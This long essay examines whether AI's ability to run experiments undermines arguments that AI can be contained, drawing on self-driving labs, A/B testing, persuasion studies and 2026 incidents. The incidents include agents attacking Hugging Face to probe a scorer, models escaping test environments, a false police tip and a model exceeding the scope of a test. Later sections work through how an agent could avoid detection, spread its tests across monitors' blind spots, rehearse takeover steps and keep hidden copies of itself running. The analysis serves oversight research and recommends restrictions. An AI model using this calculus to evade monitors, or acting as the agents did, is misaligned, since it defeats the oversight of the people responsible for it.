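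Even a rare fault can matter in a long series of experiments. If a robot makes 5,000 movements and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, it will fail about five times on average, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. Benjamin Burger, who built the Liverpool robot, said the biggest challenge was making it robust. Attwood (2026), in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*, reports the same difficulty in a laboratory for heat-resistant coatings, where robots have to both handle liquids and work at a furnace.

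Robots in most self-driving laboratories don't check their work as they go, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). If a robot puts a tube slightly out of place, the next step may go ahead anyway. LIRA uses a camera and an AI model that interprets images to spot such errors and help the robot correct them. Better AI could therefore reduce how often people have to fix errors, though someone would still have to replace broken parts and empty bottles.

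Noise can waste as many experiments as a poor search strategy. GPT-5's early notes recorded that results from identical mixtures varied by more than 40 per cent. Ginkgo's staff found that some ingredients were forming solid particles or were too concentrated for the robots to dispense accurately, so they changed the solutions. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17 per cent. Reaching that precision by repetition alone would have taken more than five times as many tests of each mixture. GPT-5 detected the problem in the data, but people had to examine the liquids and fix it.

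### Searching a list and deciding what to measure

A self-driving laboratory usually searches a list of possibilities that people wrote. The Liverpool robot had 98 million possible experiments, but its additives were three dyes, two surfactants and three salts, according to Chemistry World. If the best mixture had needed a substance outside that list, the robot couldn't have found it even by running every experiment.

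The A-Lab's failures show the same limit. It failed to make 17 of its 57 targets, and for 11 of those the main problem was a slow reaction. Chemists normally respond to this by raising the temperature, heating for longer, or grinding the product and heating it again. The A-Lab's learning program could not choose any of these, so running it for longer would not have tested them. When people ground some of the failed products and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the targets.

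A language model can at least suggest additions to the list. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 chemicals that Ginkgo had not offered it, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Some had been important to the previous record, although GPT-5 proposed them before it received the paper describing that record. It also asked for enzymes, but Ginkgo couldn't buy most of them. People had chosen the project's goal and decided how to measure success. They had also written all the instructions for the robots, and GPT-5 couldn't give the robots a new kind of task.

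Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with King as the senior scientist, have since let an AI system choose the questions as well. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how they combined language models, automated logical reasoning and a robotic laboratory to study yeast. They gave the system earlier studies and information about the yeast's genome and metabolism. It then identified questions worth asking, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its hypotheses. In the 2004 study, researchers had given the robot a single question whose answer they already knew.

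The system at Chalmers shows that the loop can start from a broad body of knowledge and still lead to experiments that work in a real laboratory. Wik calls the results new biological discoveries but gives no success rate or comparison with human researchers, so it is unclear how well the system chooses questions. King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova expect such systems to take over routine cycles of proposing and testing hypotheses, while people set priorities and judge the wider significance of the results.

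An AI that can choose which question to investigate may also lack the equipment to answer it. An AI that recognised the ambiguity in the A-Lab's X-ray patterns could have proposed a different kind of measurement, but if the laboratory lacked the right instrument, people would have had to install it or run the test elsewhere.

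## What do experiments on people through online platforms show?

A large website can get an answer from an A/B test in a week or two, and it doesn't have to wait for reactions to finish or for somebody to refill the bottles, as a self-driving laboratory does. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). People are also hard to predict, so online platforms are a good place to find out how much experiments can help where prediction is poor.

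### Predicting people from records

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job.

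The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than with no information about the family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, even though their methods were very different.

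The six outcomes could have been unusually difficult, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Height and household income were much more predictable, with R² values of 0.62 and 0.53. But a model that used only a child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the full procedure. The study used standard methods, and newer AI methods may do better.

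Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother eventually noticed and brought him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. The records up to age nine could not have revealed the move, but his mother could correct the problem without predicting it because she was there to see it.

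Lundberg and colleagues call errors like the one about Charles irreducible. A better algorithm can't remove them, but better data sometimes can. A Dutch contest shows how much the right data can matter. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some models learned from official records of four million people, going back as far as 1995, and others from a survey of about 1,000 people.

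| Best model trained on | Share of new parents it identified | Share of its predicted parents who had a child |
|---|---|---|
| Official records | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model still did at least as well after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. Much of its success came from a question about whether people intended to have children. Asking that question is an experiment in the broad sense used here, and a thousand answers to it were more useful for prediction than a vast set of records collected for other purposes. More of the same records would have helped very little, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people. A large language model and another advanced AI model, both trained on the records, did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees.

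Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far chance limits any such prediction by simulating the randomness of conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. They put the highest achievable score for the survey sample between 0.86 and 0.94, on a measure that combines the two rates in the table and has a maximum of 1. The best survey model scored 0.76, so an agent might improve on it, but asking more questions could not make its predictions certain.

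### The same songs in eight worlds

Predicting what a crowd will do can be harder still, because people copy one another. Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

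All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar visitors, but different songs became popular in each. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the website ranked the songs by popularity, which made the counts more prominent, success became more unequal and less predictable.

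A simplified model shows how copying can make success unpredictable. Suppose two songs start with one download each, and each visitor downloads one of them, choosing each song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. After many visitors, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An agent could learn this rule by running many such markets, but it still couldn't predict which song would win the next one.

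The agent could, however, influence which song wins. The winner is unpredictable because the process magnifies small early differences, so a small early push can change the result. If the agent added eight false downloads to the first song at the start, that song would have a 99.8 per cent chance of ending up with more than half the downloads. Real listeners have tastes of their own, which would weaken the effect, and a website might detect the false downloads.

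### What trials find that experts miss

In 2012 an employee working on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by adding the first line of the text below. The idea stayed on a list for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to program. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recount in *Introduction and Motivation* that the change raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. It was the most profitable idea in Bing's history, though nobody had expected it to be.

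Such successes are rare. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and finds a simple change with such a large effect only once every few years. Most ideas fail, even though someone thought each was worth building. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects companies' own estimates of how many of the ideas they test are real improvements, then calculates how many apparent improvements would be false alarms. That number depends on a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement.

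| Where the ideas were tested | Ideas that work | Apparent improvements that are false, with 80% power | With 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. If its tests have 80 per cent power, they will detect 80 of the 100. At the usual standard of significance, about 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also look like improvements by chance, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes will be false. If the tests are so small that their power is 20 per cent, they will detect only 20 real improvements, fewer than the roughly 22 false ones. An agent that thought of better ideas would therefore have more successful tests and could trust those successes more.

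One published experiment, with 919 visits, reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements on a web page raised the share of people who clicked by 55 per cent. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, and found increases of 0.73, 0.29 and 0.16 per cent, none of them clearly different from zero. Before the first results came in, they asked 87 people with experience of A/B tests to guess the effect, and the median guess was 0.1 per cent. Experts may be good at judging how large an effect is likely to be, even if they can't tell which of many ideas will work.

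Scientists who study behaviour also find it hard to predict which ideas will work best. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a method for comparing many ideas at once, in one large group of people and with the same measure of success. In a well-known example, 30 scientists designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021) reports that 45 per cent of the programmes significantly raised weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges had failed to predict which programmes would do best.

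Only 8 per cent of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks were over. It is also unclear how widely the winning idea would work. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that the participants were members of one gym chain who had signed up for a programme to build better habits, and that the rewards were Amazon points. He suspects that researchers would learn as much by testing a few ideas in several settings as by testing many in one.

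### Answers that are expensive, misleading or impossible to get

Some effects matter a great deal to the experimenter but are too small to measure affordably. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao showed this with 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). In the typical experiment, the range of uncertainty about the campaign's rate of return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

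An advertising campaign's effect on spending is hard to measure because purchases vary so much from one person to the next. Suppose a campaign costs 14 cents per person, half of each extra sale is profit, and individual spending has a standard deviation of $75. The campaign breaks even if average spending rises by 28 cents, and makes a 25 per cent return if it rises by 35 cents. By the sample-size rule given earlier, distinguishing a 35-cent rise from no rise takes about 730,000 people in each group. To know whether the campaign is profitable, the company must distinguish 35 cents from 28, which takes about 18 million people in each group. The advertisements for that test would cost about $2.6 million.

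An agent that buys advertisements to run experiments may not get a fair comparison. Google's advertising system shows each ad to the people it predicts will click on it, so two ads reach different kinds of people. In one study that Kohavi and colleagues criticise, researchers planned to show two ads equally often, but Google showed one 65,495 times and the other 83,331 times. This is the hospital's problem from the first section, with Google's software in the place of the doctors. The company that owns the platform can assign people at random, but an outsider may have to accept however the platform assigns them.

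Experimenters also have to choose a measure they can collect within a few weeks, and it may be a poor guide to the long-term result they want. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that filling a search page with advertisements would raise revenue at first but drive people away. Bing therefore weighs revenue against signs of user satisfaction, such as how often people come back. That helps only if the company already knows which short-term signs predict the long-term result.

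People in one group can also affect people in the other. For example, a website might let 100 holiday flats that all fill up every weekend, and test a new page that makes visitors book faster. Visitors who see the new page take 60 flats and those who see the old one take the remaining 40, so the new page seems to raise bookings by half. But when the website shows the new page to everyone, it still lets 100 flats. A larger test would give a more precise estimate without removing this error. The website could instead show each town only one version of the page and compare towns, but it would have far fewer towns than visitors to compare.

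Some decisions can't be tested this way. For example, a company can't both merge with a rival and stay separate to see which turns out better.

### AI that learns from experiments on people

Language models can hold thousands of conversations at once, so they can take part in experiments that would once have needed many interviewers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. After a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

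The researchers then used the results to make the models more persuasive. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

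Information about the individual made little difference to how persuasive the models were. Some versions were given the person's starting opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The models were more persuasive when they gave people more facts and evidence, real or apparent. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The experimenters had rewarded changes of opinion, which false claims can also produce.

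*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a different problem, changing what people do. In these experiments, which involved 14,779 British adults, newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked people to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

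Of the eight strategies tested, giving people information about the issue changed opinions the most but got the fewest signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. An agent trying to get signatures would therefore have picked the wrong strategy if it had measured opinions. The rankings may differ because the conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but mainly got signatures from people who already did.

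Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to talk to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people's attention may be harder than choosing what to tell them.

Companies already train AI on what people do. Engineers at Meta used records of how often people had clicked on earlier advertisements to train a language model to write new ones. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a ten-week A/B test with almost 35,000 advertisers, in which people clicked on the new model's ads 6.7 per cent more often than on those of a model trained to imitate good examples. Meta had the click records because it owns the platform, and they contained the results of an enormous number of small experiments.

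An AI agent could propose changes to a website, program them, test them and use the results to choose the next ones, but the number of visitors would soon limit how many changes it could test, however many it proposed. At Airbnb, the average successful change to the search system raised bookings by 0.3 per cent. If 5 per cent of a website's visitors normally buy something, a test needs about 34 million visitors in each group to detect an improvement of that size. A website can run many tests on the same visitors at once by assigning them to groups separately for each test, but this doesn't reduce the number of visitors each test needs.

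### When users prefer the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

According to OpenAI's later account, the update had passed its experiments. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the measurements looked good.

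The A/B tests were probably right about which version users preferred. But OpenAI also wanted replies that were honest and good for people, which users may be unable to judge when they click. Testing more users would have made the company more confident in the same mistake. In this case, the opinion of a few people who knew what to look for was better evidence than a favourable experiment.

### Experiments without consent

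The participants in the persuasion trials had agreed to take part, and the petition researchers explained the study to them afterwards. By contrast, members of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds did not know about a University of Zurich experiment there until April 2025, after the researchers had told the forum's moderators. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts made to look like they belonged to people. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

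Many members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Most people in an experiment may not notice it for months, but when they find out, the experimenter can lose the chance to use the results and the access needed to run more experiments.

### Moving a crowd and steering a person

Experiments work best for an agent that needs to change an average. If an AI could repeat the petition result with 5,000 people, it could expect about 985 extra signatures without knowing who would sign, and random variation would rarely change the total by more than about 70. If it needed one particular person's signature, the same conversation might raise the chance of getting it from 40 per cent to 60, which would still leave a 40 per cent chance of refusal.

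An agent could do better with one person by adapting to their responses. Personal information helped only a little in the political trials, which suggests that this is harder than many people fear. But those models had only a few facts about each person and at most ten turns of conversation, so the trials don't show what an AI could do after talking to somebody every day for a year.

The outcome of a single event, such as an election, can also depend on an average effect across many people. If a candidate is one percentage point behind, the gap would close if half of one per cent of voters changed sides, and experiments could help an AI find the messages most likely to persuade them. The AI would still have to get enough voters to listen, while the other side tested its own messages. Even if the AI accurately estimated how many people a message persuades, it would not know from this whether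 a scandal in the last week of the campaign would matter more.

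## Does the ability to experiment weaken the case that AI can be contained?

The containment argument in the first section has two premises: an agent must predict complex systems to take control of anything important, and greater intelligence doesn't make those systems predictable.

Experiments weaken both premises of the case that AI can be contained, so unpredictability alone is poor protection. An agent may be able to steer a system by feedback without a long forecast, as the pinball player did, and for other plans it needs to know only an average. Some things, such as the next roll of a guard's die, stay unpredictable, but a few good tests might reveal much of what an agent would want to know.

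An agent also has to be able to run those tests, however, and this suggests a better version of the argument.

1. To take control of important things, an agent would need information that it can't work out from what it already knows.
2. It could get much of this information only from experiments, which take access, time and repetition.
3. People can deny the agent these things, or notice its experiments and stop it.
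4. So even a very capable AI would probably fail.

The original argument relied on facts that hold whatever people do, such as the fact that chaos limits forecasts. The new argument relies on its third premise, which is about how people behave, and people can be careless, slow or under pressure to allow more.

### An experiment on the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent had a computer security problem to solve, and an automatic scorer would judge the result. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying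 to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

These agents ran into a limit on their information and tried to overcome it by investigating. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in tests so that the others could learn from the results. Similarly, an agent can study a trap by risking a copy of itself. METR reports that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

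The agents still wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and much of their work went into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not built.

The agents' ignorance did not protect Hugging Face, because they attacked the company to find out how the scorer worked. They would have had little reason to do so if they had already known. This is a weakness in both versions of the containment argument, because a failed attempt to take control may still do serious harm. An agent that lacks information may also overestimate its chances and try something that a better-informed agent would not.

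Wrong information may have contributed to other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

### The price of exposure

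An agent that people are watching pays for a test partly in exposure, the risk that somebody will notice the test and work out what the agent is doing. Suppose each test has an independent probability p of exposing the agent. The chance that nobody notices any of n tests is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that any one test is noticed, is 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 tests all go unnoticed and a 0.004 per cent chance that 1,000 do. The agent reaches an even chance of exposure after 69 tests. If p is 0.01 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 tests all go unnoticed, and the agent reaches an even chance of exposure after about 6,900.

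The number of tests depends on what the agent is trying to learn and how well it designs the tests. The table applies the formula to some of the problems from the section on experimental design. In the last row, each person in the experiment counts as one test.

| What the agent wants to find out | Tests | Unnoticed if p is 1% | Unnoticed if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty change among 1,000, with reliable tests | 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
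| The same, with tests that are wrong 20% of the time | 59 | 55% | 99% |
| The same, with tests that are wrong 45% of the time | 1,380 | 0.0001% | 87% |
| Whether a message raises a response rate from 5% to 6% | 15,200 | almost 0 | 22% |

Well-designed experiments save an agent time and also help it stay unnoticed. A programmer who tested versions at random would need about 670 reliable tests to find the faulty change. If each test had a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, she would have about one chance in 840 of going unnoticed. With the ten best tests, she would have about nine chances in ten. A limit on the number of tests is therefore a weak restriction on an agent that chooses them well, provided the tests are reliable. The limit is much stronger when effects are small and results are noisy.

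The risk of exposure can also lead an agent to gather less information. In the earlier example of a plan that gains 100 or loses 300, one test that is right 90 per cent of the time was worth 54 to the agent, and three were worth 65.5. Now suppose that each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the agent, and that an exposed agent loses 300 and cannot carry out the plan. One test is then worth about 19. Three tests are worth about −34, which is worse than giving up the plan.

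This deterrent works only on an agent with something to lose. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next week anyway might lose very little if it were exposed, so it might run the tests or go ahead without them.

### When the chances are not independent

The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of being detected, but the same people and programs usually watch all of an agent's tests. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the monitoring can't detect a certain kind of test at all, and a 50 per cent chance that it detects each one with a probability of 2 per cent. The average chance of detection is still 1 per cent per test. But the probability that 1,000 tests all go unnoticed is now 50 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent, because monitoring that can't detect this kind of test will miss every one of them. People can therefore rely on large numbers of tests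 to expose an agent only if their monitoring has no such blind spot. They can reduce the risk by using several kinds of monitoring that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

Dependence can also work against the agent. Fifty similar strange requests form a pattern, even if each one alone may look like a mistake. People who find one test can also search past records for others. After Anthropic found its fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

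A search on this scale depends on AI. A person who read one of the 9.2 million transcripts every minute, without a break, would need more than 17 years. Even with AI, Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that also had internet access. That group included the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and which Anthropic identified in August.

### Noticing late and stopping late

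On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

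The tip did little damage because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. But a spam filter can stop a message without anybody learning where it came from. The case is weak evidence about AI experiments, because nothing suggests the model was trying to learn how the police would respond. It is better evidence of how long an AI's action on somebody else's website can go unexplained.

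Delays like this can matter more than the chance of detection. Suppose an agent runs one test an hour, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. On average, it would be exposed after 100 tests, or about four days. If people then took 81 days to act, the agent would run another 1,944 tests, for a total of 2,044. With a monitor only a tenth as sensitive, but people who acted at once, the agent would be stopped after an average of about 1,000 tests, roughly half as many.

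Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for models that are trying to break out of a test environment or have unexpectedly reached the internet. When it finds one, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent may still learn from the blocked attempt that the route is closed, but it has no time to use that knowledge because the task has ended.

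Speed also helps defenders, as it helped the trader who could undo an AI's daily interventions in a share price. A reader commenting on Heninger and Johnson's essay adds that defenders can get by with much less intelligence than an intruder if they observe and correct faster. AI systems act faster than people, but people can remove some of that advantage by delaying important actions. For example, a bank that holds every large transfer for a day can stop a thief cleverer than its staff if they check the transfers in that time.

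### Experiments that are part of the job

The exposure calculation covers tests that an agent has to hide, so it doesn't apply to experiments that people employ an AI to run. Suppose a charity asks an AI to improve its fundraising emails, and the AI runs 200 A/B tests in a year. It learns which messages make people act, and nobody is suspicious because the AI is doing what the charity asked. The same knowledge might help an AI that wanted to raise money for itself.

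An AI can learn from its ordinary work how people respond to messages, how a chemical process behaves or how a company approves its spending. It is much less likely to learn how the company's security staff would react to a break-in, unless its job is to test security. An AI with hostile aims might therefore be well informed about most of its plan but not about how people would resist it.

An AI also needs a way to carry what it learns from one job to the next. A language model doesn't usually remember one conversation in another unless somebody gives it notes, shared files or further training, so developers can restrict what an AI accumulates without restricting its experiments. But memory also helps make an AI useful, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled their findings even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

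### Dependence on other people

Sokolsky points out that an AI would depend on people to carry out its experiments. This matters for containment as well as speed, because each helper may ask what a test is for, as other sceptics of takeover stories also emphasise. A secret laboratory needs a building, staff, deliveries and a convincing explanation, and any employee might report it. If a project needed 20 people and each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be only 36 per cent.

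Automation weakens this protection by removing people who might have noticed something. If robots reduced the staff to two, the project would go unreported 90 per cent of the time. The automated laboratories described earlier still needed people, but each improvement reduces the number needed.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, expect a very capable AI to depend less on human helpers than people assume. They suggest that it could combine many tests into one complicated test and work out the separate results by reasoning, or replace many requests to a laboratory with a single request. This would reduce the risk of detection as well as the delay. If 100 orders each have a 1 per cent chance of attracting attention, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them go unnoticed. A single order strange enough to have a 30 per cent chance of attracting attention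 would go unnoticed 70 per cent of the time. To catch such an order, a laboratory would have to examine its purpose and not just count orders.

Their argument is plausible for tests that an agent can combine, but they give no example of anyone replacing a long series of secret experiments this way. Combining tests also requires the agent to know enough to design the combined test correctly. If a complicated order fails, the agent may not know which part went wrong.

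Sceptics of AI takeover point out that nobody has described a takeover plan in enough detail to show that it would work. Their opponents reply that ruling out one plan does little to rule out plans nobody has thought of. Analysing a single plan can't settle the disagreement, but uncertainty about an AI's possible plans is a reason to restrict its access to things that many different plans would need.

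### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A smarter system doesn't automatically get a bank account, a laboratory or authority over people. They add that these limits should be external, which makes their claim partly a recommendation. The claim holds only as long as people keep the limits in place, and a company that gives an AI a laboratory and a budget removes two of them.

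They also accept part of the experiment reply. They say the error no forecaster can avoid isn't fixed, since better polling improves forecasts. By the same reasoning, an AI that could run its own polls could forecast better than one that couldn't. This shifts the question from how intelligent an AI is to who collects the data and who can use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think people should rely on predicting how AI will affect society. They note that few observers foresaw the harm chatbots would cause by flattering users, and that the AI manipulation of elections many had called imminent had not happened when they wrote. Unpredictability therefore makes planning harder for the people containing an AI as well as for the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen harm and recover from it. Backups and spare capacity, for example, can help against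 an attack that nobody could have predicted.

They are more optimistic about keeping control of an AI with the wrong goals, which they say doesn't seem particularly hard. The incidents of 2026 count against this. Leading companies had strong reasons to keep their models inside test environments, and repeatedly failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less serious cases, says that Claude got around restrictions and submitted forms on real websites, including some run by government agencies, though the effects were minimal. None of the incidents shows that control is impossible, and many involved mistakes that people could correct, but they do show that a restriction developers intended may not actually be in place.

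The unpredictability of individual people gives a narrower reason for hope. Heninger and Johnson think it might make precise, long-term control of a person harder. A reader commenting on their essay adds that an AI that had to keep correcting its influence would lose that influence when the person went away for a while. An easy precaution could be to let people make important decisions about an AI after some time away from it, or with a colleague who hasn't talked to it.

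An AI may need only one favour from one person, not lasting control over anybody. Suppose it asked 1,000 people for something they ought to refuse, and each had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing. At least one would almost certainly agree. But if each of the others had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting the request, at least one would almost certainly report it. The AI's success would then depend on whether anyone acted on the report before it could use the favour.

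### Can a takeover be rehearsed?

If an AI takeover were a single event, like a coup, the AI would have to act without first testing the whole plan, and against people who had never faced such an attempt. This is the best remaining argument that information limits would restrain a capable AI.

The AI could rehearse parts of the plan, but each rehearsal would risk exposing it. Suppose the plan has ten steps and the AI rehearses each one 100 times without a failure. As the earlier rehearsal arithmetic showed, each step could still fail about 3 per cent of the time, so the AI could count on all ten succeeding only about 74 per cent of the time. If it rehearsed each step 600 times without a failure, it could count on about 95 per cent, but the total number of rehearsals would rise from 1,000 to 6,000. With a 0.01 per cent chance of exposure per rehearsal, the chance of going unnoticed would fall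 from 90 per cent to 55 per cent. The chance of staying hidden and then succeeding would fall from about 67 per cent to 52 per cent, so the extra rehearsals would make the AI worse off.

These figures are reliable only if the steps don't affect one another and the real event is like the rehearsals. The second condition is especially doubtful, because people would respond to a real attempt. An AI could practise getting into a copy of a computer system thousands of times and still not know what the owners would do when they found it in the real one.

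A takeover might instead happen gradually. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators but writes in a personal capacity, describes such a path in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In her scenario, agents first keep some copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. They then recruit newer, more capable models to their group and weaken the company's security. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group comes to control the company and the development of later models. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those systems.

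On this path, the agents could learn from each stage before attempting the next, so they wouldn't need to predict the whole sequence in advance. This greatly weakens the argument from a single unrehearsed event. But a longer path also gives people more time to notice, and an agent discovered at an early stage may not get another chance. The early stages would therefore be useful practice only if the AI could fail at them without attracting attention.

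Cotra thinks the Hugging Face incident was more than halfway from the simpler cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring this, so the estimate is best read as a sign of an experienced investigator's alarm. The agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra worries that later agents could hide better, so people might not get such a clear warning again.

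### The same difficulty for people testing AI

People who want to know whether an AI would seize power also face a one-attempt problem. They can't test it by giving it a real opportunity, because a bad result might be impossible to undo. They can safely test it only in situations where it couldn't succeed, and its behavior there may not carry over to situations where it could.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 had live internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anything from about 11 to 35 per cent. The test was large enough to reveal behaviour this common, but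 if the model had behaved this way only once in 1,000 runs, 43 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of showing it. An AI in wide use might do as much work as those 43 runs every second, so behaviour too rare to appear in the test could still occur often in use.

People have an advantage over an AI as experimenters because they can put copies of it in the same starting position as often as they like, change one detail and compare what happens. The AI can't do this with the world. A company can also search its records for behaviour too rare to appear in a test. If a behaviour occurred once in every million transcripts, 481 million transcripts would contain several hundred cases, although the company would still have to recognise them.

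Both an AI and its developers have limited information, and an extra experiment can help either. If developers test an AI with live access to the internet, they may learn how it behaves there, but the AI also gets an opportunity to affect real systems and learn from the results.

### Restricting experiments and what it costs

Restricting an AI's access to experiments is useful because many different plans would need that access. Developers can decide which systems the AI may test, how quickly it gets results and how many trials it may run, even if they can't tell what it would do with the information. These limits work best against plans that depend on noisy measurements or on how people respond. They do little to stop a plan for which the AI already has enough information, and nothing to stop one it can carry out by computation alone.

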